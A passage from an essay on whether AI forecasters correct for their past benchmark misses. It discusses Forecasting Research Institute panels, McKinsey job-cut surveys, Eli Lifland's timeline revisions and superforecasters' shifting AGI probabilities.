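The best test would be to show forecasters their own misses and then ask them again for an AGI date. No group seems to have done this. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked some of its panellists about AI's impact twice, but it doesn't report showing them their benchmark errors in between. It has the scored forecasts and the AGI dates, so it could show a random half of the panel their results before asking the next AGI question.

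McKinsey's surveys come close to such a test, but for jobs. Far fewer companies had cut staff over the previous year than expected, yet the share of respondents expecting cuts over the next year rose from 32% to 39% in 2026. The 2026 respondents may have had good reasons, and they may not be the same people who answered in 2025. But anyone correcting for a visible miss would be expected to lower their forecast, and here the uncorrected error was expecting too many cuts.

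Among individuals, Eli Lifland is the closest case. In July 2022 he moved his date by ten years because of results on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks that also surprised the tournament's participants. Within eighteen months he moved it by another twelve. If he meant the first move to allow for a habit of underestimating progress, the second suggests he later thought it too small, though GPT-4 had appeared in between and may explain some of the change.

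Superforecasters as a group have raised their forecasts a lot since the tournament, though different people answered different questions. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that in 2022 they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. In spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median of 2047 if it comes. That implies about a 40% chance by 2047, roughly double the earlier figure. In the hypothetical example, the olympiad result alone would have justified a forecast anywhere from 26% to 44%, and the superforecasters had also seen three and a half years of other news.

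The starting point is also uncertain. Hadshar found the 2022 superforecasters inconsistent. They gave a median of 2060 for an AI that could pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with suspicious judges and an Atari game. But in a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance that AI able to cheaply replace all human labour, or transform the economy to a comparable degree, would exist by 2070. The change by 2026 is very large if measured from that 13%, but about thirteen years if measured from 2060, and the 2026 date is for a harder milestone and assumes that AGI arrives this century.
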